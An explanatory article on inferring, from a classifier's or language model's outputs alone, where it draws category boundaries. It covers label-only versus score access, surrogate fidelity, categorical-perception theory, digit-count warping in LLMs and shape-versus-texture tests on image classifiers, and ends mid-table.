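# Inferring how a machine learning model categorises and decides from its responses to ambiguous inputs

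## What can be observed from outside a model, and what is to be inferred?

Black-box inference about a model's categories means working out, from a machine learning model's outputs alone, where it draws the lines between categories and what it relies on when an input could belong to more than one. A person with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights (the numbers set during training) or its internal activity. Most users of commercial models have only this access. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a cloud provider rents out a model, typically for a fee per query, through an interface that returns outputs but hides the model's architecture and parameters.

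A hospital might want to know what a purchased risk model treats as a warning sign, and an auditor might want to know whether a hiring model uses information it shouldn't. The same knowledge helps people fool a model with an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. It also helps people build a copy of the model from its answers, which is called model extraction. How much any of them can learn depends on how much information each answer contains and which inputs they send.

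### Scores, probabilities and labels

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A neural network classifier computes a raw score for each category, called a logit, and picks the category with the highest logit. Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of these results. For a category i with logit zᵢ, the probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

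Suppose a classifier has three categories: cat, dog and rabbit. A sharp photograph produces the logits 5, 1 and 0. Dividing their exponentials (about 148.4, 2.7 and 1) by the sum, 152.1, gives probabilities of about 98%, 2% and 1%, which total 101% because of rounding. A blurred photograph produces the logits 2, 1.9 and 0, and so probabilities of about 49%, 44% and 7%. The classifier outputs "cat" both times. If the service returns only a hard label, which is the name of the top category without a score, a user who sends the blurred photograph cannot tell that "dog" was almost as probable.

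There are intermediate levels of access between a hard label and the logits. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five, and for the two photographs they would look like this:

| What the service returns | Sharp photograph | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | cat | cat |
| Label and its score | cat 98% | cat 49% |
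| Top scores (here two) | cat 98%, dog 2% | cat 49%, dog 44% |
| All scores | cat 98%, dog 2%, rabbit 1% | cat 49%, dog 44%, rabbit 7% |
| Logits | 5, 1, 0 | 2, 1.9, 0 |

The label-only level provides by far the least information. With two categories, each query yields at most one bit, as Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. With a thousand categories, the maximum is still only about ten bits.

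Probabilities determine a model's logits only up to a shared constant. Adding 100 to all three logits, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the division. Labels carry even less information, since multiplying the blurred photograph's logits by ten, to 20, 19 and 0, leaves the answer as "cat" but raises its probability from 49% to 73%. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) states the general rule that adding the same function to every logit, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, preserves every label. A questioner who sees only labels therefore cannot recover the model's confidence, however many queries they send.

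Language models fit the same scheme. At each step the model computes a logit for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. A chat service that returns only text gives close to label-only access, but many services pick each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

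### The decision boundary

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one category to another. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) describes a classifier as dividing the space of all possible inputs into decision regions, one per category, and defines the boundary between two categories as the set of inputs to which the classifier gives equal scores for both. With three or more categories, the definition must also require that no other category scores higher. For example, a photograph on which dog and rabbit tie for second place behind cat is not on the boundary between dog and rabbit, because the model's answer is cat.

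Someone who sees only a model's labels can observe a change only when the input crosses a decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a straight path through input space from the "dog" region to the "car" region. Individual neurons switch on and off along the path, but the output stays "dog" until it changes to "car". The observer then learns that the top two logits are equal at that point, but learns nothing directly about the neurons.

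"Near the boundary" can mean that the top two scores are almost level, as with the blurred photograph, or that a small change to the input would flip the answer. These often go together, but not always. Adversarial examples exist because a model can give an image a very high score even though a barely visible change would move it across the boundary. (Karimi and colleagues note that adversarial examples themselves lie close to the boundary and not on it, since they have already crossed.) The distance from an input to the boundary would be the more faithful measure, but *Querying Easily Flip-flopped Samples for Deep Active Learning* (2024) explains that computing it is infeasible for most deep networks with several categories. Researchers mostly use substitutes such as the gap between scores.

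### Ambiguous to people, to the model, or to both

An ambiguous input is one that could belong to more than one category. People may disagree about an image that a model classifies with confidence, or agree about one on which the model is uncertain. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) counts how often each happens, using two sets of test images with several human labels per image. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people. FER+ has 3,572 photographs of faces, each labelled by expression by up to ten people. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight image classifiers on each task and checked, for every image, whether the raters agreed with one another and whether the classifiers did.

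| Who divides over the image | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People only | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Models only | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Both | 13.9% | 38.5% |

The 50.4% is less striking than it looks, because a single dissenting vote counts as division. With 50 raters, one mis-click can move an image into the "people only" row, and the classifiers' shared answer was correct on all but 8 of those 5,044 images. The comparison also measures the models only indirectly, because eight classifiers can agree on an image even if each gives it a middling score.

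Singh and Pakrashi ran a second comparison that avoids both problems. They correlated each single classifier's uncertainty with the degree of disagreement among raters, on a scale where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they don't match at all. The correlations were 0.24 to 0.35 on the photographs and 0.41 to 0.55 on the faces, so the mismatch is real but smaller than the table suggests. They attribute it to the usual practice of training a classifier on one label per image, which leaves out any disagreement among raters. That disagreement should not be dismissed as noise. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among expert annotators often reflects ambiguity in the concept itself rather than errors.

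If people disagree about how to classify an image but the model clearly favours one category, its choice shows on which side of the vague human boundary its own boundary lies. If people agree but the model's responses are split, its boundary runs through cases that people find clear, which is a fairly direct sign that its category differs from theirs.

The exact course of the boundary between a model's categories is partly an accident of training. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 classifiers on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. All but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet members of the same group gave conflicting diagnoses for the same image, on 1.2% of images in the most stable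 group (blood cells) and 50% in the least stable (breast ultrasounds). A questioner who studies borderline answers therefore learns about one particular trained model, and the findings may no longer hold after it is retrained, even if its accuracy stays the same.

### Why an answer near the boundary carries more information

A clinical model might label patients "low risk" or "high risk" using a single cut-off on a blood measurement between 0 and 100. If 20 is known to give "low" and 80 to give "high", testing 10 would add no information, because the answer has to be "low". Testing 50 would halve the range in which the cut-off can lie, from 60 units to 30, whichever answer comes back. Six queries, starting with 50 and each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would locate the cut-off to within one unit.

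In information theory, an answer that the questioner can predict with 99% confidence carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, while an answer that could equally well go either way carries one bit. Active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled, relies on the same reasoning. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, says the central idea is that a learner can achieve greater accuracy with fewer labelled examples if it can choose them. *Active learning using region-based sampling* (2023) describes the common intuition that successive queries gradually constrain where the boundary can be.

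How informative an answer is, though, depends on the questioner's uncertainty, not the model's. The two coincide in the blood-test example because there is only one cut-off and the questioner knows there is only one. A deep network's decision regions need not be connected, as Carlini and colleagues note, so a separate "dog" region may lie inside what looked like a solid "cat" region. An answer from deep inside that "dog" region would be very informative to somebody who did not know it existed. Questions near a known boundary help locate it more precisely, but finding unknown boundaries takes a broader search.

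What an observer can infer also depends on what the service returns. If it returns probabilities, a single answer of 51% to 49% shows that the two categories are almost tied. If it returns only labels, the observer needs at least two inputs that get different labels to establish that a boundary lies between them.

### Three things to infer

People who study a model from outside may be trying to infer any of three things, and good evidence for one can be nearly useless for another.

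The easiest thing to infer is which inputs a model places in a category, such as whether "cat" includes lions, cartoon cats, or a cat's tail sticking out from behind a sofa. Hard labels are enough to check any given image, though nobody can check every possible image.

The model's decision logic, meaning which features it relies on and how it combines them, is harder to establish. Suppose that every apple in a training set was red and every pear green. A classifier could then sort the fruit by colour or by shape, and it would give the same answers either way on ordinary test images from the same source. A green apple helps distinguish the two possibilities, because its colour suggests a pear and its shape suggests an apple. Ambiguous inputs are worth constructing mainly because they separate features that normally occur together. One green apple isn't conclusive, because the classifier might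 weigh both features and colour might happen to outweigh shape in that photograph.

The third target is the model's internal representation, the pattern of activity that encodes an input before the model answers. Researchers are asking about it when they test, for instance, whether networks show categorical perception, as people do when they discriminate more sharply between items on either side of a category boundary than between equally distant items within a category. Outputs give only limited evidence about representations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Models that behave alike may still have quite dissimilar representations.

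Some internal differences between models cannot be detected by any query. Jagielski and colleagues give examples for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. Shuffling the order of the units in a layer also has no effect on the outputs. Identifiability is the question of whether a model's outputs determine its internals, apart from changes like these. For some networks they very nearly do, and researchers have recovered the weights from labels alone.

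### When a copy matches the original

A common way to study a model, or to steal it, is to fit a second model, called a surrogate, to its answers. How much anyone can conclude about the original from the surrogate depends on how well the two match. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three standards. The loosest is equal accuracy, which requires the surrogate to get as many inputs right as the original does. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong. The strictest is functional equivalence, which requires identical answers on every possible input.

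A copy can be as accurate as the original and still disagree with it on many inputs. Suppose a task has two categories and 100 test inputs, and the original and the copy each get 10 wrong, so both are 90% accurate. If they err on the same 10 inputs, fidelity is 100%, but if they err on different inputs, they disagree on 20 and fidelity is 80%. Klabunde and colleagues show that, in general, the rate of disagreement between two models is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum of the two, capped at 100%.

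Jagielski and colleagues measured where real copies fall within these limits. They trained copies of a classifier for small images of clothing under very favourable conditions, in which they knew the details of the original's training and varied only the sources of randomness. At a base accuracy of about 90%, the copies agreed with the original on about 93% of test images, so the errors overlapped a good deal but not completely. Even when the researchers reused the original's random seeds, so that only tiny irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic remained, agreement reached only 93.7%.

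Agreement was far lower on unusual inputs. With different seeds, it fell to 67% on adversarial examples and 60% on random noise. Ordinary clothing images evidently do little to determine where the boundary lies in regions that contain no such images. A fidelity figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the set of inputs used to measure it. Ito and colleagues build this into their definition of equivalence for hard labels, which requires agreement on all but a small fraction of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Full functional equivalence is impractical to test. Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking it is NP-hard in general (no known method does it efficiently in every case), even for someone who has the weights of both networks.

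## Why does behaviour near a category boundary reflect what is inside a model?

The idea that behaviour near a boundary reflects internal organisation comes from research on hearing. Liberman and colleagues (1957) asked whether listeners distinguish two speech sounds more easily when they belong to different categories than when they belong to the same one, given a similar acoustic difference. They generated syllables that changed in even steps from "b" through "d" to "g". Listeners heard abrupt switches instead of a gradual change. *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* describes how the probability of hearing "b" fell rapidly and how, further along the series, "d" switched rapidly to "g". *Categorical Perception* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2021) recounts that American listeners were also better at distinguishing "ba" from "da" than two versions of "ba" that were physically just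 as far apart.

This is categorical perception, which psychologists have since also found in colour, faces and musical intervals. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) lists three signs of it: an abrupt change in how people label the items, a peak at the boundary in their ability to tell neighbouring items apart, and a warped internal representation in which items on opposite sides of the boundary lie further apart than equally spaced items on the same side. Experimenters can observe the labelling and the discrimination, but in people they usually have to infer the warping.

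Better discrimination at a category boundary does not necessarily reflect how a listener perceives the sounds. A listener who remembered only the labels would also discriminate best there, because they would do well on pairs that straddled the boundary and have to guess on all others. *How musical experience affects tone perception efficiency* describes a strict version of categorical perception, in which labelling completely predicts discrimination, and notes that listeners often distinguish sounds within a category better than this version predicts. People's answers can also be more abrupt than their perception. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which listeners heard words on a scale from "beach" to "peach". Even when they clicked on the beach, they looked more at the peach if the sound was slightly closer to "peach". Similarly, a classifier's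 hard labels can hide graded scores.

### Why training stretches the space near a boundary

Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot and Jean-Pierre Nadal have developed a theory of why learning categories should warp a system's representation. Their theory starts from noise, because the activity of biological neurons varies randomly even when the input stays the same. Engineers often add similar noise when they train artificial networks. A common method is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units.

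Noise causes the most errors near a boundary. In the blood-test example, suppose the cut-off for "high risk" is 50 and internal noise can shift the value the model uses by up to 3 units in either direction. A patient at 80 will still get the right label, but a patient at 51 may not. Halving the noise around 50 would therefore prevent errors, but halving it around 80 would not.

A network can reduce the effect of noise by stretching its internal space, so that the same change in the input produces a larger change in its internal activity. The same amount of noise then causes a smaller error in estimating the input. Well inside a category, small differences between inputs don't affect the right answer, so the network loses little by representing those inputs almost identically.

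### The two kinds of sensitivity

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) express the argument in *Category learning in deep neural networks* using two versions of Fisher information, which measures how strongly a probability distribution changes when a quantity it depends on changes slightly. Here that quantity is x, an input's position along a dimension that matters for the category, such as how nearly the top of a handwritten 4 closes to form a 9.

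Categorical Fisher information, or categorical sensitivity, measures how quickly the category probabilities change with position x. It is F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability of category y at x, P′ is its rate of change with x, and the sum runs over all categories. It depends on the data, not the network. Neural Fisher information, or neural sensitivity, is the corresponding measure F_code(x) for a layer's noisy activity. The larger it is, the more easily an ideal observer of that activity could tell two nearby inputs apart.

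Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that minimising its average over all possible data requires the last layer before the decision to preserve as much information about the category as it can. In a wide layer with little noise, the information lost to noise is approximately

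½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx,

where P(x) is how common inputs at x are. The loss is large wherever the category changes quickly with x but the activity does not. A network with unlimited capacity could make F_code enormous everywhere and lose almost nothing. A real network has limits, so it does best to concentrate its sensitivity where categorical sensitivity is high. Under one information-theoretic limit the best solution is for the two to be equal, F_code = F_cat. Other limits give other relationships, but neural sensitivity still rises with categorical sensitivity.

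The simplest case has two categories and one dimension. Suppose the probability p of one category follows a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where k sets how steep the curve is. Its rate of change is kp(1 − p). Putting this into the formula for both categories gives

F_cat = [kp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = k²p(1 − p).

This equals 0.25k² at the boundary, where p = 0.5, and 0.0475k², about a fifth as much, where p = 0.95. Discriminability grows with the square root of neural sensitivity, so if the two sensitivities match exactly, two neighbouring inputs at the boundary will be about 2.3 times as easy to tell apart as an equally spaced pair near p = 0.95.

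A network can lose less information by being more sensitive at the boundary than elsewhere. For example, let k = 1, and suppose that half the inputs are at the boundary, half are at 95%, and the network has two units of neural sensitivity to divide between the two points. An equal split loses about 0.074 units of information. Giving 1.4 units to the boundary and 0.6 to the 95% point reduces the loss by 13%, to about 0.064.

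Categorical sensitivity does not always peak exactly at the boundary. For any two categories, it equals p(1 − p) multiplied by the squared slope of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On a logistic curve that slope is constant, so the peak is at p = 0.5. If the log odds climb faster on one side, as they do when one category is more varied than the other, the peak moves to that side. Suppose two equally common categories follow bell curves with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9. The boundary is at about −0.09, but the peak is almost exactly at 0, where the more varied category has a probability of about 60%. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the displacement is usually small, though it can be large if one category is far more varied.

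The theory describes an optimum, and its main formula depends on restrictive assumptions. It assumes that the network adapts to the full distribution of the data, while real networks learn from a finite sample. It also assumes that the categories overlap and that the representation has far fewer relevant dimensions than units. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal expect the conclusions to hold more widely, and tested them on trained networks.

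### Measurements inside image classifiers

Their first test used three overlapping clouds of points on a plane, for which they could calculate both sensitivities exactly. They trained a network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 32 units each to separate the clouds. After training, neural sensitivity was highest along the borders between the clouds and greatest for movement straight across a border, as the theory predicts.

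They then trained a larger network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and examined how it represented a series of 31 images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9. Averaged over ten training runs, neural sensitivity in the last hidden layer peaked where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9. The same pattern appeared in a series from 1 to 7 and in a network with four hidden layers. Many individual units also changed their activity fastest in the transition zone, although some did not respond to any image in the series.

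Neural sensitivity is hard to compute in deep networks, so Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used a simpler measure in their 2021 study. They took the cosine distance between the patterns of activity for neighbouring images, which depends on the angle between the two patterns. The MNIST test later showed that cosine distance and neural sensitivity were almost identical apart from scale, which makes the earlier results more convincing.

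In the 2021 study's networks, the distances along a series from 4 to 9 were roughly flat before training and had a clear peak at the boundary afterwards. In a network with three hidden layers, the peak grew with each layer.

Photographs gave a similar result. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs with about 95% accuracy. They then showed it computer-generated images that changed from a dog to a cat, then to another cat, another dog, and back to the first dog. In the last hidden layer, only images on opposite sides of the cat–dog boundary were far apart. The first layers showed no such separation at the boundary and responded most to a tongue sticking out of the mouth, which changes many pixels but has no bearing on whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

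In VGG16, a 16-layer classifier trained on photographs in a thousand categories, the separation between categories depends on both training and depth. Separation here means how clearly the distances between images from different categories exceed the distances between images from the same category. It was flat across the layers of an untrained copy. In the trained network, it was barely higher than in the untrained copy for the first layers, then rose with depth. An answer near the boundary is therefore a better guide to the layers just before the decision than to the network as a whole.

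### Digit counts in language models

Language models do not learn a fixed set of categories the way these classifiers do, but Cacioli found a similar warping in how they represent numbers. Cacioli tested whether six models from five families, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, place an extra gap between numbers with different digit counts.

Cacioli put each number from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", recorded the activity at every layer, and used this to calculate the distance between each pair of numbers. Cacioli then compared how well two formulas predicted the ranking of these distances. One used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms, so 4 and 5 should be further apart than 14 and 15. The other added a fixed amount to the distance for any pair that straddled 10. A second experiment used the numbers from 70 to 130, with the boundary at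 100.

The formula with the added gap fitted better at both boundaries, in all six models and at every layer in the middle half of each network. The table gives the average improvement in the rank correlation, and a negative figure means the added gap made the fit worse. The hot/cold column is from a comparison using temperatures, and the last column shows whether the model distinguished one-digit from two-digit numbers when asked.

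| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Hot/cold | Told digit counts apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.023 | +0.319 | −0.062 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.060 | +0.268 | −0.038 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | +0.063 | +0.279 | −0.027 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.035 | +0.162 | −0.009 | Yes, but switched at 11–12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +0.087 | +0.476 | −0.039 | No |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | +0.032 | +0.305 | −0.069 | No usable test |

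The logarithmic formula alone fitted well around 10, with best correlations of 0.60 to 0.93, so there was little left to improve. Around 100 its best correlations were only 0.14 to 0.44, which left more room for improvement, so the larger gains there do not show that the warping is many times stronger.

The distance between consecutive numbers is a more direct measure. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere. At 15, where the digit count doesn't change, the corresponding ratio was close to 1 in every model, and adding a gap made the fit worse. A control at 150 was less clear, because adding a gap there improved the fit slightly, by 0.012 to 0.042.

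Three of the five chat models showed the warping but did not separate one-digit from two-digit numbers when asked to choose between two options. Cacioli concludes that a model can have the geometry of a category without being able to report the category. But the form of the question may explain part of this failure. Mistral mostly chose an option by its position in the list. When Cacioli averaged over both orders, Mistral's answers were close to 50% for every number, so they are weak evidence about whether it has the category.

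### Learned categories or input format?

Researchers disagree about whether categorical perception arises because learning a category warps the representation, or because the format of the input already contains a break that carries over into the representation. The two explanations are hard to separate in people. *Categorical perception and language evolution* describes evidence that infants can at first distinguish the sounds of all languages, and later come to group together sounds that their own language does not contrast.

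For image classifiers, the comparison with untrained networks strongly supports learning as the cause, because the images and architecture were the same and only the training differed. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, also separated the effect of category learning from that of mere exposure. Their network first learned to reproduce lists of binary features without category labels, then learned to sort the lists into two categories. After each stage, they measured the distances between the lists' representations in the hidden layer. When only a small share of the features distinguished the categories, the second stage generally moved the categories apart and drew the members of each together. When most features did, the distances hardly changed, because the categories were already far apart.

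Cacioli argues that the digit-count effect comes mainly from format. Going from 9 to 10 adds a character and, in most of the models, a token. "Hot" and "cold" are also familiar categories, but temperatures are written in the same format at 21°C and 23°C, and none of the six models showed warping there. When Cacioli gave the models 17 invented words, such as "blicket", and told them the order, there was only a slight gap at the position corresponding to 10, with improvements of 0.004 to 0.017. The base version of Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed about as much warping as the instruct version, so that later training cannot be the cause.

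These results rule out instruction training, but not learning in general. Llama's tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, turns 9 and 10 into a single token each, so the model receives two arbitrary code numbers that don't indicate how many digits each number has. Llama must have learned the internal separation between 9 and 10 from how the two numbers are used in text. Cacioli accepts that the warping arises during the initial training, from the statistics of digit strings, and that "hot" and "cold" have a vague boundary that shifts with context. The study shows that a model can develop this geometry without explicit instruction in the category, but not that format alone produces it. The most direct test would be to look for the same gap in an untrained language model.

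The cause of a boundary affects what someone who sees only outputs can infer from it. A sharp change at 10 might reflect something the model has learned about quantities, or it might be a by-product of how people write numbers.

### From internal warping to visible answers

All these studies measured the warping using the models' internal activity. An outside observer cannot see that activity and has to rely on a link between the warping and the models' answers.

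Cacioli tested that link by asking the models which of two numbers was larger. Four of the chat models were right at least 99.9% of the time, so their answers couldn't be used to detect the boundary, but the logits could. The gap between the two options' logits was larger when the numbers had different digit counts than when they had the same count and were equally far apart on the logarithmic scale. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average gap was 8.39 for pairs across the boundary and 7.77 for the others. The difference was statistically significant in five of the six models (all but Phi), though mostly for pairs that were fairly far apart.

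In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the layer with the most warping was not the one with the most influence on the answer. Cacioli pushed the model's internal activity along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence by 0.621, about 70 times the effect of a push in a random direction. At layer 16, in the range where warping is strongest, the change was only 0.018. Cacioli tested only this model, so the result may not hold for others, but it shows that warping can be linked to answers without the most warped layer producing them.

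An abrupt switch in a model's probabilities is weaker evidence of warping than it appears, because softmax produces one by itself. If a network's internal activity changes by the same amount at every step from cat to dog, the gap between the two logits can also grow evenly. Raising that gap from 0 to 1 increases the probability of "dog" from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 3 to 4 increases the probability only from 95% to 98%. The probabilities therefore change fastest at the boundary even though the internal activity changes at a constant rate. Converting the probabilities back into differences between logits removes this effect, but those differences reflect only the part of the activity that the final decision uses.

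An observer who has a model's probabilities can estimate how sensitive its answers are at each point along a series of inputs. Hard labels show only where the answer switches. The work of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal gives good reason to expect a trained classifier's last layers to be most sensitive in about the same place as its answers.

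## What have ambiguous images shown about how image classifiers decide?

Researchers have built many kinds of ambiguous image to find out what image classifiers rely on. Anyone with black-box access can show such an image to a classifier, but some methods of making one need the classifier's gradients, which measure how much each output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Calculating gradients normally requires the model's weights, although researchers can estimate them from the model's scores on many queries.

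| Kind of image | What the answers measure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual transition between two categories | Where the boundary lies and how abruptly the answer changes | Queries |
| Shape of one object, texture of another | Which cue wins when they conflict | Queries |
| One cue weakened or removed | How much accuracy depends on that cue | Queries |
| Same pieces arranged into two objects | Whether the model uses the overall arrangement | Queries |
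| Averaged noise | A rough template for each category | Queries, in very large numbers |
| Images on which two models disagree | Which model is closer to people | Gradients, or estimates from scores |
| Images generated on a network's boundary | Whether people disagree there too | Gradients |
| Representative boundary images | What a model's uncertain cases have in common | Gradients and internal activity |

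### Images that change gradually from one category to another

Images that change step by step from one category to another are the visual equivalent of the syllables between "b" and "g" in early research on categorical perception. In *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, Vlaar (2021) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images, to make images that lie between two MNIST digits. Volunteers and various neural networks then classified them. Networks with the same accuracy on the standard MNIST test gave different answers to these images, so test accuracy does not show how a network treats borderline cases.

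Vlaar also trained networks several times and compared the runs. On images that people found difficult, the predictions of more accurate networks varied less between runs. Some of the difference between two networks may therefore come from chance variation in training, as it did for the medical classifiers that Lockfisch and colleagues studied.

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, measured how far such boundaries are from people's. They gave Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, blends of the numerical codes for "a duck" and "a rabbit", with the share of "rabbit" ranging from 30% to 70%. They also varied the guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows the text. Nineteen people saw each of the 300 images for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit".

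Hu and colleagues gave the same images to eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. For each classifier, they averaged the probabilities for ImageNet's two kinds of duck and, separately, for its three kinds of rabbit. They ignored all other categories and rescaled the two averages to add up to 100%. They then fitted a logistic curve to the answers of both people and classifiers. The boundary is the blend at which the curve gives both answers equal probability, and the slope there measures how abruptly the answer changes.

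People's boundary was at 47% to 49% rabbit, depending on the guidance scale. The classifiers' boundaries were at 36% to 46%, so they began to favour "rabbit" while most people still chose "duck". The classifiers may have a broader category of rabbits, but the shift could also come from ImageNet's labels. ImageNet has no general category for ducks, only "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", and a generated duck that resembles neither may get a low duck score. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether the statistics of the generated images caused the shift. The shift was smaller when they repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits, and one classifier, AlexNet, favoured elephants.

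Most of the classifiers also changed their answers more abruptly than people did. This finding is less certain, because most of the published slopes lie above the upper limit of their own confidence intervals. The slope also depends on how close a classifier's probabilities are to 0 or 1, which can differ between classifiers that give identical labels.

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) introduces Mimicry, a tool that automatically searches for borderline images. It mixes features from two categories and uses the classifier's output probabilities to choose promising mixtures, without using gradients. In tests on five image classifiers, Mimicry consistently found inputs closer to the boundary between categories than two other methods did.

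### What a forced choice can hide

The people in Hu and colleagues' experiment had to choose one of two animals, and the analysis imposed the same choice on the classifiers. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, shows how much such a restriction can affect a model's answers. Agate tested LLaVA, a language model that receives images through a separate vision encoder, on 83 images with two possible readings, such as the duck–rabbit drawing. When asked neutral questions such as "What is in this image?", LLaVA almost never indicated either reading for ten of the images. It might describe a cube, for example, without specifying whether the view was from above or below. When the question named the two readings, LLaVA chose between them for all ten images, favouring one by at least 70 to 30 for seven and splitting almost evenly for the other three.

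Agate then examined the vision encoder, looking for features that respond to one reading or the other. Both sets of features were active for 50 of 69 images, but the threshold for "active" was low. Agate counted the rabbit features as active if they exceeded their median level in ordinary pictures of ducks, and about half of those duck pictures would also pass that test. The result for the duck–rabbit images is more convincing, because all 12 passed both tests, which would rarely happen by chance. LLaVA's captions for these images nearly always mentioned a duck, so the captions alone gave little reason to suspect that the encoder also registered a rabbit.

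Small changes to an ambiguous image can also change a model's answer. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) found that slightly rotating the duck–rabbit drawing changed how strongly models related to LLaVA favoured one animal over the other. A model's answer to one version of an ambiguous image is therefore weak evidence of a general preference.

### Shape against texture

An image can also be ambiguous because its cues point to different categories. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using style transfer, a technique that gives one image the surface patterns of another. One has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, assigned each image to one of 16 categories. To make the results easier to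 interpret, Geirhos and colleagues used only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly when shown separately.

Geirhos and colleagues measured shape bias, which is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, scored 22.1%, and the other three CNNs scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. The researchers concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

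They also showed that the architecture does not make this bias inevitable. They trained another ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and this model had a shape bias of 81%.

Later researchers have criticised both the images and the score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in images from this test and from one of their own. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, people's agreement on the original images was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures. Even when Kim and colleagues restricted the answers to the test's own categories, CNNs named the shape in 20% of cases and the texture in 30%. About half of the answers matched neither cue, and the shape-bias score ignores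 those. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard to recognise.

The score also does not show how well a network uses either cue. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

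Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture in these images fills the background as well as the object, which gives a CNN more texture than shape to use. The textures also contain colours and parts of outlines, so a "texture" answer may not be based on texture alone. People answered by clicking icons showing a typical silhouette for each category, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

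### Does the texture-bias conclusion survive?

CNNs trained on ImageNet followed texture much more often than people did on Geirhos and colleagues' images, but newer experiments give little support to the idea that CNNs in general depend mainly on texture when they classify ordinary photographs.

A network that relies on texture when cues conflict may still classify images accurately without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people also classified versions of the same photographs.

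| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
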